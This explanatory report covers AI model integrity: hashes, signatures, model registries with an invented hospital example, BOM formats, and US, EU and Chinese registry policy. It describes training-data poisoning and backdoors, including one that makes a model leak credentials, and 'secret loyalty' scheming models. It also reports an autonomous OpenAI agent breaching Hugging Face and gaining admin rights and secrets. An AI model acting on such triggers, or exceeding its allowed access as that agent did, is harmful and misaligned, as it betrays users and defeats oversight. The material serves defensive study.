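# Standards for AI model integrity: registries, cryptographic verification and the role of NIST

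## What model integrity means and where it can fail

An artificial intelligence (AI) model has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation. The idea comes from information security, where integrity is a goal alongside confidentiality (keeping data secret) and availability (keeping systems running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), applies the idea to a model itself, its training data and the computers that train and run it. Integrity does not imply safety, since a model can be dangerous exactly as its developer released it.

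In practice, the problem is confirming that a model is still the same one over time. Suppose a bank tests and approves a model in March, then deploys it. In October an auditor asks whether the model now answering customers is the one that passed. The model's name is little help, because a developer can update a model without renaming it and an intruder can replace a file without changing its name. The bank needs a record of what it approved and a way to compare that record with what it runs.

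The approved model is a set of files, called the model artifact. The largest files hold the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which is described in a configuration file, the weights determine what the model computes. A tokenizer splits text into the units the model processes, and a chat template arranges a conversation into the single text the model receives. Some artifacts also contain program code. The small files matter as much as the large ones, because someone who edits the chat template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights, and a check that covers only the weights will miss the edit.

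### What a hash and a signature guarantee

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking models as they load, gives two properties that such a function must have. It must be infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest (collision resistance), or to find an input that produces a given digest from the digest alone (preimage resistance). For practical purposes, then, changing one weight among billions gives a different digest. An organisation can record a model's digest when it approves the model and recompute it months later. If the two values match, the bytes are the same.

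This comparison is only as reliable as the recorded digest. If a download page offers both a file and its digest, an intruder who controls the page can replace both, and the check will pass. A digital signature addresses this weakness. The publisher signs the digest of the files with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out the matching public key. A recipient recomputes the digest from the received files and uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that value.

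However, the guarantee is tied directly to the key and only indirectly to a person or company. Anyone who steals the private key can make valid signatures, and a recipient who trusts the wrong public key will accept a model from the wrong publisher.

### Four claims that people confuse

When a supplier calls a model "verified", the word may stand for any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

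- The bytes are unchanged. A matching digest supports this.
- The publisher is who it says it is. This takes a valid signature and a reliable link between the key and the organisation.
- The history is known. This takes a record of provenance: where the model came from, who made it, from what data and by what steps.
- The behaviour is safe. Only testing and analysis of the model bear on this, and tests cover only the conditions that the testers thought to try.

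Evidence about a model's history is often missing. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs examined Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and found that in most cases the developers had not disclosed the training data, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A signature on an account of a model's history identifies who vouches for that account, which can still be incomplete or false.

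A model with a complete and accurate history can still behave badly. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used those repositories in training its R1 model, and according to Banerjee and Aarne, the text gave users a way past the model's safety guardrails. If DeepSeek had signed R1 and published a complete and truthful list of its training sources, a downloader could have correctly confirmed the bytes, the publisher and the history. Every genuine copy would still have contained the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the details deserve some caution, but the argument does not depend on them.

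Conversely, a model may still behave well after its weights have been changed. For example, a technician might store them at lower numerical precision to save memory, which changes nearly every byte.

Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior" in their joint guidance on open-weight models, Help Net Security reports. This means confirming by cryptographic signature that the file received is the file published, and only then studying what it does. The paper's reason is that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The order makes sense because a test result applies only to the files tested. If nobody can identify those files, the result cannot be applied to the copy in use. If a model has no signature, the two companies recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

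Neither company treats provenance as sufficient. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announces research on finding backdoors in open-weight models and describes a scanner that looks for them. Such a scanner is useful because a valid signature does not establish how a model behaves.

### From training to use

A model is trained, approved, distributed, converted, loaded and then used to answer customers. An attacker could change something at each of these steps.

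Attacks on training usually target the data. Developers take much of the text for pre-training, the long first phase, from public sources, so an outsider can plant material there without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters. The attacker may not need much text. Banerjee and Aarne cite researchers at the AI developer Anthropic who found that 250 malicious documents could backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Applying that number to models outside this range is an extrapolation. Post-training, the later phase that shapes how a model responds to requests, draws mostly on private data. An attacker there generally needs inside access, but can then study the filters and design the poison to pass them.

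An insider might also train a poisoned model separately and replace the real weights with its weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums and signed checkpoints against this swap. Checkpoints are copies of the model that developers save during training. Signing does not protect against poisoned data, because the developer unknowingly signs the poisoned model.

Evaluators acting in good faith may approve a model that contains a backdoor, because a backdoor that needs a trigger may stay dormant in every test. Even when the tests are sound, anyone able to edit the approved model's registry entry could replace its digest with that of another model, whose files would then match the entry.

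Distributing a model gives outsiders more opportunities to tamper with it. Gan and Ghodsi consider attackers who intercept a model on its way to or from a hub (a site that stores and distributes models), compromise the hub itself, or alter the files after they reach the user's own storage. A model can also be altered without a break-in, since anyone may modify an open-weight model and republish it. An organisation that downloads the republished version may get a model that lacks the original developer's safeguards.

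Integrity checks are harder to apply when organisations deliberately convert a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples), merging it with another, compressing it or changing its file format. The converted model no longer matches the approved digest, and because everybody expects that mismatch, someone who controls the conversion software could hide an extra change. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that even without tampering, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. A user who checks only task performance may not notice that the protections have weakened.

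Loading a model can also compromise the computer that opens it. Some formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known, store a model as program objects, and opening such a file can run whatever code its author put in it. Other formats describe the model as plain data, and developers often present these as the safe choice. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested that assumption on loading tools that advertise security features. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that let a malicious model file run arbitrary code, including some in the "safe mode" setting of the Keras machine-learning library. They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. Hubs scan uploads for malware and suspicious code, but F5 Labs advises against treating these scans as a guarantee.

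A user who queries a model over a network sees only the text it returns. Whoever controls the server could load a different model, or change the instructions that accompany each request, without altering the approved files on disk. Gan and Ghodsi narrow this gap by checking a model as it enters the memory of the graphics processor that will run it, ideally before every use. Their method assumes that the machine doing the checking is secure, which a customer of a remote service cannot verify from a digest.

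### Sabotage and subversion

An attacker may tamper with a model to make it perform worse, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, or to make it serve the attacker, which they call subversion. Sabotage might make a model less capable or slower to run, and ordinary benchmarks and performance monitoring tend to expose this.

Subversion covers a wider range. Banerjee and Aarne place systematic political bias at the mild end, where evaluators can find it by asking many questions on sensitive topics. A basic backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets its trigger. One of their examples is a coding model that introduces subtle vulnerabilities when it recognises a government codebase. The most severe form is what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judged that models at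 the time of writing could not do this but might be able to in the near future.

They also argue that integrity has had too little attention compared with the theft of weights. In their view, the market takes care of availability because an outage immediately costs a company revenue. Confidentiality is covered by a detailed report from the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which includes a threat model and a defensive framework. They write that integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance, and they want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help fill this gap. Their comparison is a judgement about published frameworks, not a measurement of spending or effort, and they grant that companies have reputational reasons to prevent integrity failures. Gan and Ghodsi, writing from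 a computer security background, similarly describe the machine learning supply chain as a subject that has only recently gained attention.

The value of hashes and signatures depends on which attacks matter most. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data first, and these tools are weakest against it. They rank direct edits to finished weights lower, with swapped models as the main exception, because they consider such edits easy to spot. They argue that deleting weights leaves zeros behind, and that adding random noise raises the model's error well above the values logged during training.

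A later experiment gives reason to doubt the low ranking. Help Net Security reports that the security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. An edit this small and targeted may not look like deletion or noise, but it changes the digest, as any edit would. Comparing digests is therefore more useful than the ranking suggests.

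### Documented cases

The evidence so far consists of a few incidents and demonstrations of uneven quality. Gan and Ghodsi cite an insider attack at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which an intern sabotaged internal models. They attribute this and several other attacks to the lack of any check that models and data were authentic. That explanation fits if the intern altered finished files, but if the intern interfered with training, the model would already have been sabotaged when it was signed, and the signature would not have revealed the tampering.

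A subversion attack can require few resources. In a demonstration with no victims, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, the backdoor's trigger caused it to disclose the project's credentials. According to Help Net Security, the researchers warned that hardly any of the tools organisations now use would detect such a backdoor. Users could have detected the change by comparing the altered weights with a digest from Alibaba, but not by checking a third-party distributor's own valid signature.

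For the most advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne discount financially motivated criminals as likely attackers because they expect the work to be difficult and the return small. But the demonstration on a small open-weight model was cheap, and a thief has an obvious use for stolen credentials.

The most serious incident for anyone who downloads models is the breach of Hugging Face, whose hub hosted over 2.1 million models by the count of Digregorio and colleagues. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure through a malicious dataset. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical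 timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises it, reporting that the agent took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, gained administrator rights over several internal clusters of machines and obtained write access to source code.

Hugging Face says it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site) after an OpenAI agent attacked it. According to the passage of Hugging Face's report reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test for AI systems.

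The company's checks on its own software are better documented than its checks on users' models. The published container images and software packages matched their expected digests, and a review of the source code found no unauthorised changes. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary describes a similar comparison for hosted model files. The finding about models appears to rest on logs used to reconstruct the agent's actions, which are good evidence but weaker than checking each file against its expected digest. The logs were also hard to read. A simple search recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the agent's encoding.

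Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly calls such results "bounded findings". The agent may have had the access to ship an unauthorised package even though none shipped. Hugging Face engaged outside forensic specialists, but noze still listed independent confirmation as missing after the July report. OpenAI (2026) arranged an assessment with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, but it concerned the behaviour of OpenAI's models, not the state of Hugging Face's files. An organisation that had recorded a model's digests before 9 July could determine whether that model's files had changed by downloading them again and comparing the digests.

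### Standards, guidelines, regulations and certificates

Whether an organisation must make such a comparison, or merely would be wise to, depends on the kind of document that asks for it.

- A standard is a document in which a recognised body, usually by consensus, sets out requirements or methods for common use; compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract demands it.
- A guideline recommends a practice and binds nobody.
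- A regulation is a rule with legal force, which a public authority can enforce.
- A certificate is a written statement, normally from an independent body, that a product, system or organisation meets a stated requirement; in cryptography the same word means a file that ties a public key to an identity.

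## What a model registry records

Organisations usually list the models they approve in a model registry, a maintained record of each model's versions, file digests and approval status. The word "registry" also refers to storage services such as Docker Hub, from which people download packaged software and models, and to the databases in which some governments list AI systems. One product may perform two separate functions for an organisation, supplying files and recording which files the organisation has agreed to run, for what purpose and until when.

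A registry entry combines statements from several sources. The publisher describes how it trained the model, a tester reports a score, and a manager accepts the risk. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that every statement about a model identify who made it. Readers can then decide whether to trust that source on that subject, and can trust it less if the statement proves false. A registry also needs to record who made each statement, because an entry may include both a hospital's own test result and a publisher's advertised score, which may deserve different weight.

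### The fields of an entry

The name and version let people find and refer to a model's entry, but they do not establish which files people mean, because whoever packages the model chooses the name and version. Harbor's *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, a guide from an open-source registry project, describes a tool that generates a definition file with the model's name, architecture, family and format. The user may then edit that file.

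The publisher field identifies who released the model. It should give the organisation's legal name and the public key used to verify its signature. The site that supplied the files should be recorded in a separate field, since another company often runs it.

File digests identify the exact bytes of a model. A 2026 conference presentation, *ModelPack*, lists the contents of a typical model: weights split over several files, an index of those parts, tokenizer files, configuration files, a vocabulary, a licence and a readme. The registry should hold a manifest with a digest for each file. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests also computing a digest of the whole manifest, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value. This root digest is the most useful field in the entry, because test reports, approvals and deployment requests can all cite it.

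Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most organisations, or their suppliers, start from a base model and fine-tune, merge or compress it. The registry entry should give the base model's root digest, then list each change in order with the name of whoever made it. If researchers later find a backdoor in the base model, the organisation can search its registry for every model derived from it.

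The manifest covers the tokenizer and chat template when they are packaged with the weights, which is not always the case. The packaging command from Docker, which makes software distribution tools, accepts a chat template as a separate file. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator's software sends before each user's message, is normally stored outside the artifact. It can change the model's behaviour as much as a template can, so the entry needs its digest too.

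Test results are useful only if the registry entry records the root digest of the files the testers ran, the date and the settings. The entry should also state what the testers did not look for, since a later reader may assume that they checked for an unmentioned problem and found nothing.

The remaining fields record decisions rather than facts about the files. The approver is the named person who accepted the risk, preferably not the person who requested the model. The approved uses limit that decision, because a model that drafts letters well may be dangerous when it calculates doses. The deployment locations show where copies are running, so that staff can find and stop them if necessary. An expiry date forces a review even if nothing has gone wrong, and a revocation ends the approval immediately.

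### An entry for an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital wants software to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay. It chooses an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights take up 140 GB. The hospital, the model, the people and the results in the table are invented. Each digest shows only the first eight of the 64 characters produced by SHA-256, a common hash function.

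| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | MR-0042, in production |
| Name and version | Alder-70B-Instruct, version 1.2 |
| Publisher | Alder Labs, public key 51d0c7ae…; the hospital checked the signature on 3 August 2026 |
| Source of the files | A public model hub, 3 August 2026 |
| Root digest | 9f2c41d7… |
| Files | 37 files with one digest each (manifest attached): 30 weight files, weight index, two configuration files, two tokenizer files, chat template, licence |
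| Base model | Alder-70B, version 1.0, root digest c83e05b1… |
| Later changes | By the publisher: training to follow instructions. By the hospital: none |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Tokenizer 27aa90f4…; chat template e61b38cc… |
| System prompt | Discharge prompt, version 4, digest 0bd97f52… |
| Test results | Report T-118, 28 August 2026, on root digest 9f2c41d7… with discharge prompt version 4: doctors read 400 draft summaries and found a serious error in 6. Nobody searched for hidden triggers |
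| Approver | Dr R. Osei, chief medical information officer, 7 September 2026, at the request of the head of clinical computing |
| Approved uses | Drafting discharge summaries that a doctor reads, corrects and signs |
| Excluded uses | Diagnosis, prescribing, direct replies to patients |
| Places of deployment | Servers GPU-3 and GPU-4 in the hospital's own data centre |
| Expiry | 7 March 2027 |
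| Revocation | None so far. The medical director or the security officer may revoke; both servers check the status before each load |

The hospital computed the digests and ran the test itself, but it has only Alder Labs' word that the company started from the listed base model. The error rate of 1.5 per cent applies to these 37 files with this system prompt. If the hospital later stores the weights at 8 bits to fit smaller machines, the new weight files will total about 70 GB and will need their own entry and tests.

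### The life of an entry

On 3 August the hospital's staff register the model. They download the files, check the signature, compute the digests and open the entry with the status "candidate". They also apply the hospital's written policy on which models it accepts. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that such a policy can include rules that signatures don't cover, such as a ban on pickle files. At this stage nobody may use the model on real patients' records outside the test.

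After the test, Dr Osei reads the report, confirms that it contains the same root digest as the entry, and signs the approval decision along with its limits and expiry date.

Promotion moves the approved model into live use. The hospital's applications request a model by a label, "discharge-live", and an administrator points that label to root digest 9f2c41d7…. The servers recompute the digests before loading the files. The coalition recommends this second check, as close as possible to the moment of use, because someone could have altered the files since the download.

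In January, Alder Labs releases version 1.3. The hospital opens a new entry for it, repeats the tests and then moves the label. It marks the old entry "superseded" but does not delete it, because a patient may complain in March about a summary from October, and investigators would need to know which model drafted it.

A model is withdrawn when its permission to run expires or is revoked. Staff record the reason, use the list of deployments to find each copy, and search the registry for models derived from the withdrawn one. Some commercial products already enforce part of this cycle. For example, SambaNova, which makes AI chips and servers, uses a configuration format that requires a life-cycle status for every version of a model.

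### How registries fail

The most common failure is a document that names a model without giving its digest. Suppose the hospital's report said only that Alder-70B-Instruct 1.2 had passed. If Alder Labs then corrected the chat template and uploaded the files again under the same version number, the report would appear to cover files that nobody at the hospital had tested. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the paperwork would look complete.

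Movable labels cause a similar problem. SambaNova's format lets an operator define aliases, which are alternative names that route requests to a model. Storage services for software containers let publishers attach a tag such as "latest" to one version today and another tomorrow. These labels are convenient because an administrator can replace a model without editing every application that uses it. However, an organisation should approve a root digest rather than a label, because the label can later point to a different model. It should also keep a dated log of which digest each label pointed to.

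Entries also become outdated. Someone copies the model to a third server without updating the list, or an approval expires while the model keeps running. Nothing breaks, so nobody notices until the hospital withdraws the model and misses a copy. The hospital reduces this risk by setting its servers to reject any model whose entry has expired. That works only on servers configured to check, so staff still need to search their machines periodically for unregistered copies.

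A compromised registry is more dangerous because an intruder can make a false record look genuine. The risk differs between stores and approval records. For stores, model signing lets users detect whether a malicious or compromised distributor has altered a model, whatever route the files took, but only if they check the publisher's signature against the right key. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore goes too far in claiming that signing completely eliminates the risk of such alteration. Even when users check correctly, a distributor could supply an old version with a known flaw, whose signature is still valid, or hide the fact that the publisher has withdrawn it.

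The coalition also wants stores to verify signatures between upload and download, and to reject models containing files not listed in the signed manifest. It concedes that these checks add little for users, who should verify models anyway, but says they help stores detect tampering on their own systems. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows why such detection matters, because the company appears to have relied on logs to conclude that nobody had altered its users' models.

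The publisher's signature does not cover the hospital's approval record, so an intruder with write access could swap the root digest or extend the expiry date. Dr Osei can make such changes detectable by signing the whole entry with a key stored outside the registry. If the hospital also keeps a log that allows additions but no alterations, it can detect someone restoring an older entry with a valid signature.

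### Formats for exchanging entries

An organisation can keep its registry in any database, but a supplier and a customer can exchange records easily only if they share a format. The *Software Component Verification Standard* from OWASP, a software security foundation, lists CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID as formats for a bill of materials, the machine-readable list of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX now have fields designed for AI.

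CycloneDX introduced its machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM, in version 1.5 in 2023. The ML-BOM treats a model like any other component, with a name, version, supplier and hashes, and attaches a model card. The card can describe the model's task, architecture, training datasets, performance measurements, intended uses and known limitations. A separate pedigree section can list the models it was derived from.

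SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added an AI profile in version 3.0 in 2024. The profile covers a model's type, training, metrics, limitations and assessed safety risk. Typed relationships can link the model to its training data, test data and ancestor. An optional date marks when users should reassess the artifact, much like the hospital's expiry field. Both formats allow digests but don't require them, so a valid bill of materials may not identify any specific files.

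ModelPack, a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), defines a way to package AI models that builds on the format developers already use to distribute software containers. The packaged files form layers, and the manifest must give the digest of each layer. According to the introduction to an early version (CNCF, 2025), ModelPack holds only part of a model's metadata and treats the files as opaque binaries for the sake of compatibility. The main parts of a ModelPack record are a descriptor, the digests of the layers and a configuration section, according to the technical documentation on pkg.go.dev.

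| Information | CycloneDX ML-BOM | SPDX AI profile | ModelPack |
|---|---|---|---|
| File digests | Optional | Optional | Compulsory for each layer |
| Base model | Pedigree section | Relationship to ancestor | In an attached document |
| Tokenizer and chat template | As listed components | As listed files | As packaged files |
| Test results | Performance measurements | Metrics | In an attached document |
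| The user's approval and its limits | General-purpose fields only | General-purpose fields only | No dedicated field |
| Expiry | General-purpose fields only | Optional date | No dedicated field |

The hospital could therefore store the model as a ModelPack package, accept a CycloneDX or SPDX file from Alder Labs, and keep its own decisions in its registry. The root digest would connect the three, but this requires some care because a ModelPack layer may wrap a file in an archive, and the archive's digest differs from the file's own.

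Repackaging a model also causes a mismatch. Docker has its own model format, and CNCF's *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) describes work to make it compatible with ModelPack. Docker's packaging command now writes either format. According to the documentation of Docker's conversion code on pkg.go.dev, the formats use different names for the same facts. For example, the number of parameters is "paramSize" in ModelPack and "parameters" in Docker's format. Converting a package therefore rewrites its small configuration file, which changes the manifest's digest even though the weights stay the same. An organisation that keeps the digest of each original file can still recognise the model.

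### The READ AI Models Act

The United States has no common template for describing AI models, and a bill before Congress would have NIST pilot one. Representatives Sarah McBride, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *READ AI Models Act* (H.R. 6461) on 4 December 2025. The template would be voluntary, and developers could complete only the parts relevant to their sector. *McBride Introduces Bipartisan READ AI Models Act*, from McBride's office, compares the template to a "nutrition label".

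As introduced, H.R. 6461 suggested fields for the model's name, its developer, where the developer is incorporated, the release date, the training data cutoff date, the supported languages and the terms of service. The House Science Committee's June 2026 revision, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461* (2026), adds evaluation results, including those on unlawful bias and public safety, and a "model specification". It defines the specification to include the system prompt, any other input hidden from the user, and the written principles and rating instructions that developers used in training. That definition may be broad enough to cover parts of a chat template.

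Neither version mentions a digest, hash or signature. A nutrition label is printed on the package it describes, but without a digest, nothing connects a completed template to a specific set of files. The hospital could hold a completed template for Alder-70B-Instruct 1.2 and still be unable to tell whether it described the copy on its servers. Both versions let NIST's director add any other information the director considers appropriate, so the gap would be easy to close.

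NIST would have to publish a draft or outline and accept public comments for at least 60 days. Within a year of starting the pilot, it would publish the template and guidelines and report to Congress on whether the pilot worked. All of this depends on funding from Congress.

The House Science Committee considered the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026). It adopted the revised text and an amendment that bars "foreign countries of concern" from contributing to or joining the pilot, then sent the bill to the full House by 35 votes to 0. If NIST interpreted the amendment as covering companies based in those countries, the pilot could exclude Chinese developers, who publish many of the open-weight models that American organisations download.

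Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of 17 September, none of the AI bills the committee had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Obernolte said that the House might combine them with other AI bills and vote in December. Also in September, he and nine other representatives asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They cited recent incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face.

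The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again. House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI legislation by that date, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (24 November 2026), but it is uncertain whether a combined bill would keep the documentation pilot. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), though the bill's 35–0 vote suggests that it could find support under either party.

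### Registers that governments keep

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select applicants. Annex VIII lists what a provider must enter and keep up to date, including the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. The provider also names the EU countries where it offers the system, and supplies its declaration of conformity, instructions for use and any certificate with its expiry date. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use. Most of the database is open to the public, but entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

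Annex VIII does not require a file digest. It does ask for any additional unambiguous reference that allows people to identify and trace the system, and a provider could put a root digest there. The omission partly reflects what the database covers, since one high-risk system may contain several models along with ordinary software. A provider that substantially modifies a system must have its conformity assessed again, but a member of the public could not use the database to discover that the provider had changed the model inside. (The Act deals with tampering separately, in its cybersecurity duties.)

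China's filing system covers services offered to the public. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 24 of those rules requires the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information the provider will make public. The provider must report changes to these details within ten working days. Neither article requires a digest, so a regulator can look up who offers a service but cannot use those details to check whether the provider still runs the model it assessed.

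NIST has proposed a register with much stronger protection against alteration, though for ordinary software. *Blockchain-Based Secure Software Assets Management (BloSS@M)* (Iorga, Goren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system through which US federal agencies would buy, share and track software. NIST published the draft as Internal Report 8500A on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 26 June. It is a concept for discussion and doesn't require agencies to do anything.

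The system would keep its records on a blockchain, a ledger of which many participants hold identical copies. NIST's *Introduction to Blockchains* explains that the software groups transactions into blocks and cryptographically links each block to the one before it, so nobody can alter an old record without leaving evidence. Only approved agencies could take part. One channel of the network would handle their security authorisations, and another would let authorised members find software, obtain licences and track each asset until it is retired. Access rules in the programs that run on the ledger would limit what each agency can see.

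A model registry could borrow several parts of this design. The append-only record would expose an intruder's edits to the hospital's entry. BloSS@M would also check the National Vulnerability Database, the US list of known software flaws, and alert agencies to new flaws in software they use. A model registry would benefit from the same connection, because revocation depends on learning about flaws. The committee that approved the READ AI Models Act also approved H.R. 9333, a bill for a national database of flaws in AI systems.

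The comparison has limits. A blockchain protects a record after someone enters it but does not ensure that the original entry is accurate. *BloSS@M*, NIST's overview of the project, includes avoiding a single point of authority among the project's aims. Yet a designated service provider would set up the channels and assign permissions, so much would still depend on one participant. The overview also describes agencies leasing software and returning it to a shared pool. An agency that returned an open-weight model could still have a copy of the files, which the ledger would not show.

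### Proposals for a national registry of large models

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a broader kind of register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that governments lacked basic knowledge of the most powerful models and that developers should have to register them. They were concerned more with oversight than with integrity, since a government can hardly decide what rules models need without knowing which models exist.

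Hadfield developed the idea with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Their registry would record a model's architecture, its size, and the computing power and data used to train it. They also examine which test results it could usefully include. They would enforce registration mainly by requiring other businesses to deal only with registered models, which would give a cloud company or a hospital its own reason to check the registry.

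The United States briefly had something similar. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training, their test results and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In July 2026, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would again require disclosure. According to Saxena, developers of the most capable models would publish information about them, report safety incidents and undergo review by independent organisations.

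Critics of a compulsory registry can point to the burden on developers, especially small ones, which may not have a legal department to handle the filings as larger rivals do. Supporters can answer that a threshold would limit registration to developers of the largest models. These developers already know their models' architecture, size and computing power, so reporting this information would cost little compared with training. Evaluations are more expensive, so the argument is weaker if the registry requires many of them.

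Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because developers regard their training data and architecture as trade secrets. McKernon and his co-authors want the registry to safeguard this information, so the public would see only part of an entry. A partial entry would be enough for checking integrity. A digest does not reveal the weights, so even the developer of a secret model could publish one, and an auditor with access to the files could check them against it.

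However, a registry of confidential filings from every leading developer would attract spies and criminals. The best way to reduce this risk is to collect less. A registry does not need to hold model weights, and one limited to names, dates and digests would contain little worth stealing. An intruder might still want to alter the records, and a replicated ledger like NIST's would help guard against that. But replication would also make secrets harder to keep, because each additional copy is another place to steal them from.

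Open-weight models are the hardest for a registry to track because anyone can change a single weight, which gives the file a new digest, and publish it under a new name. No registry can keep up with every altered copy. Requiring businesses to use only registered models would keep unregistered versions out of hospitals and banks that obey the rule, but would do little to stop criminals from running them on rented computers. It might also stop a hospital from fine-tuning Alder-70B-Instruct for its own needs, unless the rules gave it an easy way to register the result.

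A national list of digests would still help anyone who wants to check that their copy is unaltered. The hospital could compare its root digest with the one on the government's list, without relying on the hub that supplied the files. This would work only if Alder Labs, the registry and the hospital all computed the root digest the same way.

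## How model files are hashed

Alder Labs, a government registry and the hospital could each hash the same 37-file model without error and still get different root digests. One might list the files in a different order, another might use a different hash function, and the third might leave out the licence. A registry entry should therefore state both the root digest and the rule that produced it.

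### From a directory to one digest

A program usually hashes a model in three steps. It computes a digest of each whole file, writes a manifest with one line per file giving the file's path (its folder and name) and digest, and then hashes the manifest to produce the root digest. For the hospital's model, which has 140 GB of weights, the manifest is about 4 KB and the root digest is 32 bytes.

Changing one byte of a weight file changes that file's digest, which changes a line of the manifest and therefore the root digest. Deleting or renaming a file also changes the manifest and the root digest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), an article from the software company's research blog, demonstrates this on a small IBM language model. The check fails when the configuration file is deleted after the directory is signed.

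The manifest must list each file's path along with its digest because software finds files by name. Suppose a model comes with two chat templates, one for the public and one for staff. If someone swapped their names, a bare list of digests could still match. The publisher and user must also agree on details such as line order, because any difference in the manifest's text changes its digest.

The open-source project Sigstore offers a library that hashes model files. It uses SHA-256 by default, part of the SHA-2 family standardised by NIST, and also supports BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. In version 1.1.1 of the library, called *model-signing*, the signed statement lists file paths with their digests. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for such lists, or manifests, in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*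 (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the format treats weights, configuration files and tokenizers as one unit, with a single signature over the whole manifest.

Red Hat explains why two simpler approaches don't suit models, and a manifest avoids the problems with both. If a publisher packed everything into one large file and hashed that, a small edit to the configuration would mean hashing all 140 GB again. If it signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files that don't belong together, such as the weights of version 1.3 with the chat template of version 1.2.

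### What an attacker would have to break

To replace the hospital's approved model without changing its registry entry, an intruder must find a different file with the same digest. A hash function has second-preimage resistance if this is infeasible. The approved file is fixed, so the intruder can vary only the replacement. With SHA-256, trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Known shortcuts for very long files lower that number, but the attack remains impractical.

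A dishonest publisher has an easier task because it controls both files. It could prepare a harmless model and a backdoored one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for testing, and deliver the other later. The backdoored model would match both the digest and the signature. The publisher would have to break collision resistance by finding any two different files that share a digest. With SHA-256, that takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far fewer but still infeasible.

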